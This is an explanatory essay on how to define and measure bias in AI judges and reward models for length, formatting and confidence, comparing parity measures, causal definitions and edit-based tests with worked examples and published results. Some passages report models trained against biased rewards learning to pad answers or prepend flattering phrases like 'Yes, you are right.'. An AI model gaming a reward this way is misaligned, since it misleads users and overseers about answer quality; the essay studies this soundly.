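# Defining bias in AI judges when the biasing feature is partly legitimate

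## AI judges and attributes that are part of quality

An AI judge is a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. Developers use AI judges to compare chatbots, to choose training data and to supply the reward when training other models. Roughly, a judge is biased when something other than the quality of the answers systematically affects its verdicts. Researchers have reported bias towards long answers, answers with headings and bold type, and answers in a confident tone.

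An AI judge that tends to pick whichever answer comes first in the prompt is biased, because the order of presentation has no bearing on an answer's quality. Bias is harder to define for length, formatting and confidence. Each is an attribute, a feature of the answer whose influence on the judge is in question, and each can also make the answer better. A finding that scores rise with length therefore doesn't establish whether the judge is biased. A good judge may also produce some of that rise, and definitions of bias differ on how much.

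### How judges and reward models produce scores

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of using language models as judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a cheap substitute for human raters on open-ended questions, which have no reference answer to check against. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer at a time, but these scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

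*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical prompt for scoring a single answer. It contains a description of the task, the user's instruction, the answer, a rubric describing what earns each score from 1 to 5, and sometimes a reference answer worth 5. The judge writes feedback and then a whole-number score. The rubric is a quality standard, meaning a stated account of what makes an answer better. A set of correct answers or the preferences of a named group of people could also be a quality standard.

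Quality standards are often vague about the attributes in dispute. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by Nathan Lambert, reprints the pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues. Under this prompt, the judge must consider the depth and "level of detail" of the answers, but a few lines later the prompt includes the instruction "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." Since detail takes words, a judge can follow both instructions only by crediting what the extra words contribute and ignoring the length itself. The prompt contains no advice on how to do that.

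A reward model gives an answer a single number. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer in each pair a rater preferred. They then take a language model, add a small output layer that produces one number r for each answer, and fit it to the pairs with a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

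Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. Fitting the model minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

This procedure doesn't use the raters' reasons. If the answers they chose tended to be longer, a model that gives length some positive weight will usually fit the pairs better, whether the raters valued length, valued something that comes with length, or were careless. An irrelevant feature can therefore look just like a relevant one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same preference data, and that more data of the same kind doesn't remove the ambiguity.

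Developers then use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the model's answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Ordinary AI judges can also supply the scores. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rewards for open-ended tasks in which a judge checks an answer against each criterion of a rubric and a formula combines the results into one number. If the judge favors answers of a certain length, training then rewards the model for writing at that length.

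### What "regardless of quality" leaves undecided

Most papers define length bias in a single sentence. Zheng and colleagues, who call it verbosity bias, say a judge has it when it favours longer answers "even if they are not as clear, high-quality, or accurate as shorter alternatives". Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, write that reward models tend to "assign higher scores to longer responses regardless of their actual helpfulness". *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes it as higher scores for longer responses "regardless of whether the added text improves correctness or clarity".

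Taken literally, "regardless" describes a judge that considers only length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests for such a judge. One set of pairs compares an answer with a version padded with filler, and another compares a complete answer with a cut-off one. A judge that considers only length picks the longer answer in both sets. A judge that responds only to quality rejects the padded answer or calls a tie, but still picks the complete answer over the cut-off one. Both kinds of judge therefore prefer the longer answers in the second set. At least one of the five judges tested, a Claude model, marked the filler down and nearly always picked the complete answer.

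A milder reading is that quality affects the verdict and length has an additional effect. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this reading. Ideally, the verdict depends only on Q, the task-related quality of the answers. In practice, it may also depend on Z, a set of task-irrelevant attributes, and a judge is biased if changes in Z shift the verdict while Q stays fixed. The paper distinguishes this bias from judgment error, where a judge misjudges Q because it lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability. A judge that misses a false claim in a long answer has made a judgment error, but the answer's length may not have caused it.

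This is much clearer than "regardless", but it only works once somebody has sorted the attributes into Q and Z, and Zhou and colleagues put verbosity and formatting in Z. If an extra paragraph supplies a step that the reader needed, the added length has changed Q. To hold quality fixed, an experimenter would then have to make the longer answer worse in some other way, and it isn't obvious that a judge's reaction to such a pair would measure the effect of length. In practice, according to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), it is also hard to ensure comparable quality between separately sampled answers, and rewriting one answer at greater length may alter its fluency or style.

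The one-sentence definitions also don't specify whether the reader's time is part of quality. A judge that scores a padded answer the same as the original is right if the reader's time doesn't count, but gives too much credit for length if it does, because the padded answer is then worse.

A definition such as "favours longer answers" gives a direction but not an amount, and the proper influence of length may well be greater than zero. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes among its limitations that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and that some users explicitly ask for long answers, so the true correlation between length and preference may not be zero. If it isn't, a correction that forces the correlation to zero goes too far.

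### Making an answer better, or being evidence that it is better

An attribute can legitimately influence a score for two reasons. It may make the answer better, as when a longer answer covers more of the points the reader needs. Or it may only be evidence that the answer is better, as when strong models happen to write longer answers, so a long answer probably came from a strong model. A researcher can distinguish the two by changing the attribute and checking whether quality changes too.

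The experiments on length in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) fit the first reason. With GPT-4 as the judge, answers written to be detailed won more often than ordinary ones, and concise answers won less often. Answers lengthened by repeating the same text three times lost more often than they won. Hu and colleagues conclude that length acts mainly through the amount of information in an answer and is itself "only the surface factor". The experiments measured the judge's preferences, so they don't establish whether the added information served a reader, though the failure of the repeated answers is evidence against simple word-counting.

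The same work also contains a case of the second kind. Earlier studies had found that direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on preference pairs, makes the model's answers longer. Hu and colleagues found that the training also made people like the answers more, and that the gain looked larger when the judge compared answers of unequal length. The training therefore raises both quality and length, so a long answer becomes a sign of a better-trained model even where the extra words add nothing. Correlations alone can't separate the two reasons. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports that on MT-Bench, the question set of Zheng and colleagues, length correlated strongly with winning for both human raters and the AI judge, which is what one would expect in either case.

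Formatting, too, can be part of an answer's quality or only a sign of it. Someone fixing a tap can follow numbered steps more easily than the same instructions in one block of prose, so the layout itself makes the answer better. Headings and bold type may also be a habit of carefully trained models that are more often right. In that case they are only a clue to which model wrote the answer, and anyone can add them to a wrong one. Shinoda and colleagues give an example in which two answers explain why leaves change colour. One has bold type and several paragraphs and invents an "autumn hormone", while the other is short, plain and correct. A reward model called FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means a preference of only 50.4% for the false answer, but a developer who keeps the higher-scoring answer will keep the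 false one every time. When Shinoda and colleagues suppressed the parts of the network whose activity tracked length, bold type and similar features, the correct answer scored higher, which is some evidence that the formatting caused the error rather than a lack of knowledge about leaves.

Confidence can make correct advice more useful. A plain "yes, that is safe" helps a reader more than the same advice buried in hedges, because the reader knows what to do. If models hedge more when they are likely to be wrong, a flat assertion also suggests that the answer is correct, but inserting the word "definitely" adds no such evidence. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that a judge may score "The answer is definitely X" above a hedged answer that is more accurate.

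Using evidence of this sort is not always wrong. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which a hidden variable raises both the quality of an answer's content and its length, while length itself has no effect on preference. The reward model receives length and a noisy measure of content, and it gives length a positive weight. This is sensible for predicting preferences among existing answers, because length carries some of the information that the content measure misses. But if a writer adds words without changing the content, the reward goes up even though the answer is no better.

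Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, make the point with a company that screens programmers by their open-source work. Contributing to open source may make people more skilled, or skilled people may simply contribute more, and the company's records may look much the same either way. If contributing builds skill, applicants who respond to the screening by contributing more become better programmers, which Miller and colleagues call improvement. If their rating rises and their skill doesn't, that is gaming. They also found that a rule based only on a mere sign of skill can still bring improvement if people find it easier to raise the skill and the sign together than to fake the sign alone.

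### Causes, routes and the borrowed vocabulary

A few terms from the study of causation make these distinctions exact. A causal graph has a dot for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another when the first helps determine the second. Each variable that has arrows pointing to it also has an equation that computes it from its direct causes plus some noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that we can use such a model to predict the effects of interventions and settle counterfactual claims. An intervention sets a variable directly instead of letting its usual causes set it, as when an editor orders 300 words. A counterfactual concerns one particular case, such as how many points this answer would have covered if it had run to 300 words and everything else that shaped it had stayed the same.

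A confounder is a common cause of two variables. For example, the ability of the model that wrote an answer can confound length and quality, since it may affect both and make them rise together even if neither affects the other. A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. If lengthening an answer adds more of the needed points, and these raise the score, then the points are the mediator.

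Papers on length bias apply the labels "cause," "confounder" and "mediator" differently. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) treats length as a confounder that keeps a reward model from learning what people really want. Shinoda and colleagues treat the whole answer as the cause, the reward as the outcome, and the network activity that tracks length and formatting as the mediator. Much of the difference depends on which cause and outcome one asks about. If the question is whether length has too much influence, length is the cause, and the mediators of interest are the things that length brings with it.

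Lamparth and colleagues offer a definition that needs no causal graph. They call a feature spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are known, and structurally relevant otherwise. Each feature gets a single label, so length has to be classed as spurious or structurally relevant even when only part of its influence is legitimate. They acknowledge that a finer division would need stronger assumptions or better data, such as interventions or trusted quality labels.

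Many of the tools for distinguishing influences more finely come from research on discrimination. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner et al., 2017), for example, deals with decisions about people in lending, hiring, insurance and policing. The formal questions in this research also apply to AI judges. We can ask whether length, like sex in a hiring decision, affects the outcome, by which routes, and which of those routes are acceptable. The moral basis mostly doesn't carry over, because answers have no rights and have suffered no historical injustice, and preferring one to another need not wrong anyone. For an AI judge, an influence is "legitimate" if it is valid as a measure of quality, so the quality standard has to determine which influences are acceptable, as law and ethics do in hiring. Experiments are also easier, because researchers can halve an answer's length but can't observe how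 an applicant's life would have gone if they had been a different sex. Moral concerns do apply when an answer contains signs of its author's gender or race, which Zhou and colleagues include in their list of biases.

### Three judges of the same answers

A small invented example makes it possible to compare definitions with exact numbers. Let L be the length of an answer in hundreds of words. The number of needed points it covers is

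C = 1 + L + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with length. Each extra hundred words thus brings in one more needed point on average. The quality of the answer is

Q = 2C − 0.5L.

An answer's quality, Q, rises by 2 for each needed point (C) and falls by 0.5 for every hundred words (L), because reading takes time. Judge 1 scores answers by 2C + 0.5L, Judge 2 by C + 0.5L, and Judge 3 by Q.

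Now lengthen an answer by one unit in the ordinary way, so that the new words bring in points at the usual rate. The total effect on quality is 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. For the judges the same sum uses their own weights:

| | Weight on C | Weight on L | Total effect of one unit of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Judge 1 | 2 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| Judge 2 | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Judge 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

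An average 200-word answer covers three points and has a quality of 5. Judges 1, 2 and 3 give it scores of 7, 4 and 5. An average 300-word answer covers four points and has a quality of 6.5, and the judges give it 9.5, 5.5 and 6.5. The counterfactual for a single answer works the same way. Suppose a 200-word answer covered four points, one more than average, so its noise was +1. With the same noise at 300 words, it would have covered five points, and its quality would also have risen by 1.5, from 7 to 8.5.

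The example simplifies real judging. It assumes that the benefit of length rises in a straight line, but real answers eventually have nothing useful left to add. It also stipulates that scores and quality share one scale, which they don't in practice. Nothing in the example causes both length and quality, so comparing long and short answers gives, on average, the same figures as lengthening an answer would. With a confounder such as the writing model's ability, the two methods could give different figures.

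## Parity measures: equal scores or equal error rates

The simplest definitions of evaluator bias use parity measures, statistics that compare a judge's scores or mistakes on long and short answers to see whether they are the same, without considering what causes any difference. An auditor computes them on a fixed set of prompts and answers, called the audit distribution. Three parity measures are in common use, each with a counterpart in the study of discrimination, and which of two judges counts as biased can depend on the measure used.

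### Three kinds of parity

Let S be the judge's score, L the length of the answer and Q its quality by the quality standard. Independence asks that scores have the same distribution at every length:

P(S ≤ s | L = l) = P(S ≤ s) for all s and l.

Researchers usually check only that the correlation between score and length is zero. This is a weaker condition than independence, because the correlation can also be zero when scores rise with length up to a point and then fall. For a judge that compares pairs, independence means picking the longer answer half the time. Fairness researchers call independence demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, illustrate it with a bank that must approve the same share of loan applicants from each group, even if the groups repay at different rates.

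Equal accuracy looks at mistakes instead of scores:

Acc_longer − Acc_shorter = 0.

Acc_longer is the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is truly better, and Acc_shorter is its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. Comparing the two is the counterpart of equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as a replacement for demographic parity. Equalised odds lets decisions differ between groups only as far as the true outcomes differ. In lending, for example, group membership must not change the chance of getting a loan among applicants who would repay, or among those who would default.

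Equal meaning asks that a given score stand for the same average quality at every length:

E(Q | S = s, L = l) = E(Q | S = s).

Calibration, a term from fairness research, requires that long and short answers with the same score be equally good on average. A judge fails if long answers with a score of 7 are on average worse than short answers with a score of 7. When the judge compares pairs, its verdict must be equally reliable whether it picks the longer answer or the shorter one. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, has a stricter version, in which 30% of the people in each group who receive a risk score of 0.3 must also turn out to be positive cases.

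### Two judges, one hundred pairs

Suppose an audit distribution has 100 pairs of answers, and the longer answer is better in 70 of them. Judge X is right on 63 of those 70 and on 18 of the other 30. Judge Y is wrong on 20% of each group.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the longer answer is better | 63 of 70 (90%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |
| Right when the shorter answer is better | 18 of 30 (60%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
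| Accuracy gap | 30 points | 0 |
| Times it picks the longer answer | 75 | 62 |
| Right when it picks the longer answer | 63 of 75 (84%) | 56 of 62 (90%) |
| Right when it picks the shorter answer | 18 of 25 (72%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Right overall | 81% | 80% |

Under equal accuracy, Judge X is badly biased and Judge Y is unbiased. Under independence, both are biased, X more than Y. Under equal meaning, both are biased, but Y more than X, because Y's verdicts are 27 points more reliable when it picks the longer answer than when it picks the shorter one, compared with 12 points for X.

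Improving the judge removes this conflict only if the judge becomes perfect. A judge that is right with the same probability a in both kinds of pair is right 70a / (70a + 30(1 − a)) of the time when it picks the longer answer, and 30a / (30a + 70(1 − a)) of the time when it picks the shorter. The two are equal only if the judge is always right or always wrong. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reviews several theorems of this kind and a public dispute involving the same conflict. ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting which defendants will reoffend, had a higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. The tool's developers replied that its predictions were equally reliable for both groups.

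Independence conflicts with accuracy more directly. If the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, a judge that picks it only 50 times must be wrong in at least 20 pairs, so its accuracy can't exceed 80%.

Bad judges can also satisfy each of the three measures. A judge that flips a coin satisfies independence and equal accuracy. A judge that only counts words, and gives each answer the average quality of answers of that length, satisfies equal meaning, because answers with the same score then all have the same length, so there are no different lengths to compare. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that rates applicants by neighbourhood but not by income or credit history. If majority and minority applicants in each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the bank's scores are calibrated, but it can still use them to turn down creditworthy minority applicants.

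### Why an accurate judge may lean towards length

Judge X has a large accuracy gap but is right slightly more often than Judge Y. A judge with noisy evidence can gain accuracy by leaning towards the kind of answer that is usually better. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 pairs out of 100, and the content of two particular answers favours the shorter one by odds of two to one. The combined odds are 70 × 1 to 30 × 2, or 70 to 60, in favour of the longer answer, so it has a 54% chance of being better.

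Another judge could have evidence exactly as good as Judge Y's, with bell-shaped noise, and combine it with the 70:30 odds in every pair. It would be right on 91% of the pairs where the longer answer is better and 63% of the others, or 83% overall. It would pick the longer answer 75 times and have an accuracy gap of 28 points, almost the same profile as Judge X. Closing the gap would lower its overall accuracy to 80%, the same as Judge Y's.

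This judge uses length as a sign of quality, and we can't tell from the numbers whether it should. Favoring length helps only while long answers are still better as often as before, and it stops helping once writers learn to pad their answers. On a set where long and short answers are each better half the time, this judge would be right 77% of the time, and Judge Y would still be right 80%.

Error rates can differ between the two cases even if the judge does not use length. Suppose that when the longer answer is better, it is usually better by 1.5 points of quality, and when the shorter answer is better, it is usually better by only 0.5. A judge that ignores length and estimates the difference with a standard error of one point will be right 93% of the time in the first case and 69% in the second. Corbett-Davies and Goel call the general problem infra-marginality. If the distribution of true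 risk differs between two groups, even a rule that measures every person's risk correctly will usually have different error rates in the two groups.

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) used the accuracy gap to study judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. They treated the human raters as unbiased and reasoned that an unbiased judge should have a gap close to zero. This is true of a judge that makes no mistakes, but an uncertain judge may have a gap for either of the reasons above.

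On one benchmark, GPT-4o had a length gap of 32.9 points. Zou and colleagues computed the same kind of gap for informativeness, meaning how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply. That gap was 59 points, because GPT-4o was 85.3% accurate when the more informative answer was better and 26.3% accurate when it was worse. The more informative answer was better in about 68% of the pairs, so a judge that always chose it would have been more accurate than GPT-4o, which was right 66.5% of the time. If GPT-4o could get no better evidence from the images, it should therefore have favored informative answers even more.

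The judge could have got better evidence, though. When asked the original question directly, the judge models often gave an answer that agreed with the raters' choice, but then picked the other answer when judging. The researchers tried two remedies. When GPT-4o answered the question itself and compared both candidates with its own answer, the length gap fell to 16.9 points, but accuracy fell to 65.1%. When it corrected the errors in both candidates, merged them and used the result as the reference, the length gap was larger, at 20.3 points, but accuracy rose to 75.8%. The judge with the smallest gap was the least accurate. The corrected reference raised accuracy both where the more informative answer was better and where it was worse, so a good part of the original gap was error rather than a sensible response to uncertainty.

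### A perfect judge that fails independence

Judge 3 in the running example scores every answer at exactly its quality, Q = 2C − 0.5L, where C is the number of needed points and L is length. Longer answers in that example are better on average, so the judge's scores rise with length and it fails independence. It passes equal accuracy and equal meaning because its score always equals the answer's quality.

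To compare the judges numerically, suppose that answer lengths and the noise in C are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 100 words and one point respectively. In randomly drawn pairs of answers, the longer one is then better 70% of the time.

| | Correlation of score with length | Right when the longer answer is better | Right when the shorter answer is better | Right overall | Quality per extra 100 words, at an equal score |
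|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.78 | 100% | 73% | 92% | −1 |
| Judge 2 | 0.83 | 100% | 63% | 89% | −1.5 |
| Judge 3 | 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Any of them, after forcing independence | 0 | 71% | 100% | 80% | +1.5 |

The last row comes from the obvious correction of subtracting from each score the average score at that length. Judge 3's average rises by 1.5 for every hundred words, so its corrected score is Q − 1.5L, or 2C − 2L. Judge 1's average rises by 2.5, so its corrected score is also 2C − 2L. Judge 2's corrected score is C − L, which is half as large but ranks answers in the same order. The correction therefore makes a perfect judge and two flawed ones rank answers identically, and leaves all three less accurate than any of them was before. The corrected score depends only on how many more or fewer points an answer covers than is usual for its length, so it gives no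 credit for the points that length normally brings.

Equal accuracy and equal meaning do better here, because they classify Judge 3 as unbiased and the other two as biased. They detect Judge 2's bias even though lengthening an answer raises both its score from that judge and its quality by 1.5. Judge 2 gives too little credit for points and too much for words, and these errors cancel on average but not in each pair.

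### Methods that remove the correlation

Much of the early work on correcting reward models still aimed at independence. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) assumed that a reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They fitted a smooth curve of reward against length to answers that a reward model had already scored, then subtracted the curve from the scores. The smoothing method, locally weighted regression, fits a line around each length and gives more weight to answers of similar length. The correction requires no retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

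The method also assumes that, for any two lengths, the true difference in reward between answers of those lengths averages zero. In the running example it averages 1.5 per hundred words, which is why the correction does so much damage there.

Huang and colleagues corrected 33 real reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the better one is known. Their best version, which first subtracted a small fixed penalty per character, raised the benchmark score by 3.11 points on average, and the few models that got worse lost about a point at most. The average absolute correlation with length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The same correction for headings, lists and bold type raised the score by up to 1.86 points on average. Most of these models therefore gave length and formatting more weight than was useful on RewardBench. The gain doesn't show that zero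 is the right correlation, since a correction that goes somewhat too far can still be better than none.

The method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* corrects for length during training. A small network learns to predict an ordinary reward model's scores from length alone. The reward model then trains further on the preference pairs, with a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the network's predictions. The two alternate so that the network can fit any remaining dependence on length. The predicted score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and then flattened, sometimes dipping slightly, so a fixed penalty per word would miss much of the pattern.

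The results show what happens to the accuracy gap when a method removes correlation:

| Reward model | Right when raters chose the longer answer | Right when raters chose the shorter answer | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

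The gap falls from 24 points to 8 for the Qwen model and from 33 to 3 for the Gemma model, while overall accuracy barely changes. Raters chose the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, so a model can score fairly well by following length. The researchers attribute the lost accuracy on those pairs to the models no longer using this shortcut. That is plausible, especially since the corrected Qwen model was also better at choosing the best of eight answers, as judged by GPT-4. But the researchers doubt that the right correlation is zero, and some of the lost accuracy may have depended on length's legitimate influence.

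Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that this loss is real. People want detailed answers to some questions and short answers to others, so a method that suppresses length everywhere will misjudge answers to questions that call for detail. They trained reward models on WebGPT, a set of human preferences between answers to open questions, and tried two existing corrections. One balances the training pairs so that the chosen answer is longer as often as it is shorter. The other, ODIN, learns separate scores for length and quality and discards the length score.

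| Reward model | Correlation with length | Wrong when raters chose the longer answer | Wrong on the remaining pairs | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 19% | 64% | 62.2% |
| Balanced data | −0.11 | 44% | 37% | 59.1% |
| ODIN | −0.07 | 45% | 39% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive method | −0.02 | 30% | 47% | 63.2% |

Both corrections more than doubled the failures on what Bu and colleagues call length-sensitive data. The researchers sorted the pairs by which answer the raters had chosen, without looking at what the prompt asked for, so a pair counts as length-sensitive even if a careless rater picked the longer answer. The failure rates show that the corrections moved mistakes from one side of the accuracy gap to the other and added some, but not that the extra mistakes fell on questions that needed detail.

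The paper's own adaptive method also learns separate scores for length and quality, but a third component uses the prompt to set how much of the length score to add back. Of the methods in the table, it has the correlation with length closest to zero and the highest accuracy, but it still has an accuracy gap of about 16 points. A method can therefore have a correlation near zero over the whole data set and still use length very differently on different prompts. The gain in accuracy over the ordinary model was small, and it disappeared on a set of technical questions and with two other base models, though the adaptive method still beat both older corrections there.

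The opposite effects on accuracy in these experiments are compatible. Removing the correlation improves accuracy when a reward model relies on length more than the test data justify, and reduces it when the correction removes too much of that reliance. An auditor can tell which has happened only by comparing the verdicts with some standard of quality, which independence alone does not include.

### When parity is the trace of a causal condition

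Parity can also serve as indirect evidence for a claim about causes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the requirement that a model's output should stay the same if an attribute of the text had been different and everything not affected by that attribute had stayed as it was. They call this counterfactual invariance. Ordinary data never contain both versions of a text, so nobody can check it directly, but it leaves a trace in the statistics, and the trace depends on how the data came about:

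- If the label came first and shaped the text, as when a reviewer settles on a star rating and then writes the review, an invariant model satisfies equalised odds.
- If people read the text and then label it, and the attribute and the label are linked by a common cause, an invariant model satisfies demographic parity.
- If people read the text and then label it, and the link comes from the way somebody selected the data, an invariant model satisfies equalised odds, provided the link is spurious through and through.

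People read AI answers before stating a preference between them, so either equal scores or equal error rates could be the right parity condition, depending on why length and preference are correlated.

Every invariant model shows the trace, but some models that aren't invariant can show it too. For example, a judge could raise the scores of some answers as they get longer and lower the scores of others, changing almost every score while keeping the distribution the same at every length.

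Enforcing the wrong parity condition can make a classifier less robust. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise from a review's text whether the product was clothing, then swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. Equalised odds is the appropriate condition here because the product shapes the review. Penalising violations of equalised odds made the predictions change less under the swap, while penalising violations of demographic parity made them change more than with no penalty.

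Length poses a more basic difficulty. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer whose review is more helpful because it is longer and more detailed. An invariant model has to ignore the extra detail because the reviewer's enthusiasm produced it, even if such detail is useful in every setting. In the running example, noise is the only part of C that length doesn't affect, so an invariant judge can score only the noise. This is the 80% judge in the last row of the table. The theory also assumes that the part of the text the attribute doesn't affect is statistically independent of the attribute. If able models write answers that are both longer and better reasoned, that assumption fails, and enforcing parity discards more information than necessary.

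*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) applied the theory to reward models. The unconditional version of its method sorts answers into bins by length and adds a penalty during training whenever the distribution of rewards differs between bins, which pushes towards independence. The conditional version applies the same penalty separately among the answers that raters chose and among those they rejected. This resembles equalised odds, but it conditions on the rater's choice rather than on quality, and in the paper's causal diagram length influences that choice. If raters favoured long answers out of carelessness, the reward model can still learn some of that bias.

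For length, both versions gave better win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty, and stronger penalties moved shorter answers up the ranking. The clearest results come from a test on flattery, in which the researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen answer in 80% of training pairs and in front of the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained a language model against each reward model and sampled 50 replies to each test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 replies contained the phrase for 93% of prompts. That share fell to 63% with the unconditional version and 20% with the conditional version.

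A further test shows that a model trained with a parity penalty can have little bias because it is close to guessing. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative without being misled by words about topics such as music or acting. The conditional version had the least bias of the three reward models, but its accuracy was only around 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The ordinary model reached about 74% and the unconditional version 88%. On restaurant reviews, the conditional version was both accurate and nearly free of bias, so the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, but a small disparity is hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy.

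### What parity is good for

Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious because they use only the outcomes, the attribute and the scores. These measures are appealing because outsiders often have no other data, and going further means interpreting features or making causal assumptions, which people can dispute. But Hardt and colleagues also construct two cases that no oblivious test can tell apart. In one, the best score adds a bonus for belonging to a group. In the other, the best score uses only wealth, which directly determines whether people repay and happens to differ between groups. Outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution in both cases. For AI judges, the corresponding pair would be a score that includes a bonus for length and a score that depends only on content that long answers tend to have.

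The same obliviousness makes parity hard to evade. Under a causal definition, a judge's owner can reduce the measured bias by arguing that another route from length to score is legitimate, for instance by calling it thoroughness. An accuracy gap of 30 points stays the same whether or not that route is considered legitimate. The owner can shrink the gap only by changing the judge, the labels or the audit distribution, and an outsider can insist on keeping the last two fixed. Requiring parity only among answers with equal content weakens this protection, because someone must decide what counts as content.

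Parity is also easy enough to measure on every new version of a judge. Independence requires only scores and lengths, while the other two measures also require quality labels. If the answers stay the same and the correlation between score and length rises from 0.60 to 0.78, the change must come from the judge. The judge may now give more credit for length or less for content, but the correlation doesn't show which.

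## Scores that should not move when only the presentation changes

An auditor can test what a judge gives credit for by editing an answer's presentation, having the judge score both versions, and checking whether the score changed. This test can show more than a correlation can, because both versions come from the same writer's answer and the writer's ability can't confound the comparison. Many studies of biased judges use this method and treat any systematic change in score as bias.

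### The definition and its premises

Let x be the judge's input, consisting of a question and an answer, let s(x) be the score, and let T be an edit to the answer. The definition rests on a short argument:

1. T changes the attribute, for example by making the answer longer.
2. T preserves the answer's content.
3. Quality depends only on content, so T leaves quality as it was.
4. An unbiased judge therefore gives E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)].

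E is the average over the test answers and any randomness in the judge. Content-preserving edits are rewrites intended to satisfy the first two premises.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this equation for edits that preserve "the factual content and logical structure" of an answer, and counts any significant departure from it as bias. But an edit could preserve the facts and logic and still make the answer tedious or hard to follow, so the equation also requires the assumption that quality depends only on content.

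### Three studies that use the definition

Xu and colleagues took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and had seven judges score them from 1 to 10. They made seven kinds of edit, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version. To test length, they had a language model either add a few explanatory phrases or trim the answer to its essentials. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the original answers averaged 5.84, the lengthened ones 6.00 and the shortened ones 5.24. Human raters compared 250 of the length edits with the originals on a scale where 3 meant equal quality, and gave them 2.94 on average, so they noticed almost no difference. But this average combines the lengthened and shortened answers, so it doesn't show whether the raters minded the shortened ones more.

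Other edits attached a note to the answer without changing the answer itself. A note saying that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered the average score to 4.28, the largest drop of any edit. This may not be bias, since other people's opinions are some evidence of quality. Xu and colleagues considered this objection and found that human raters scored the answers with notes about as highly as those without. But the raters saw the two versions side by side and could tell that the answers were identical. The judge saw only one version at a time, so the note was more useful to it.

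The same researchers also looked inside three of the judges and found directions in the network's activity along which edited answers differed from the originals. Pushing the activity along such a direction made the judge score an unedited answer as if someone had edited it, and pushing it the other way brought the score of an edited answer back towards normal. They estimated these directions from pairs whose scores had moved by at least two points, so the result helps explain how a judge produces the shift but can't establish that the shift is a mistake.

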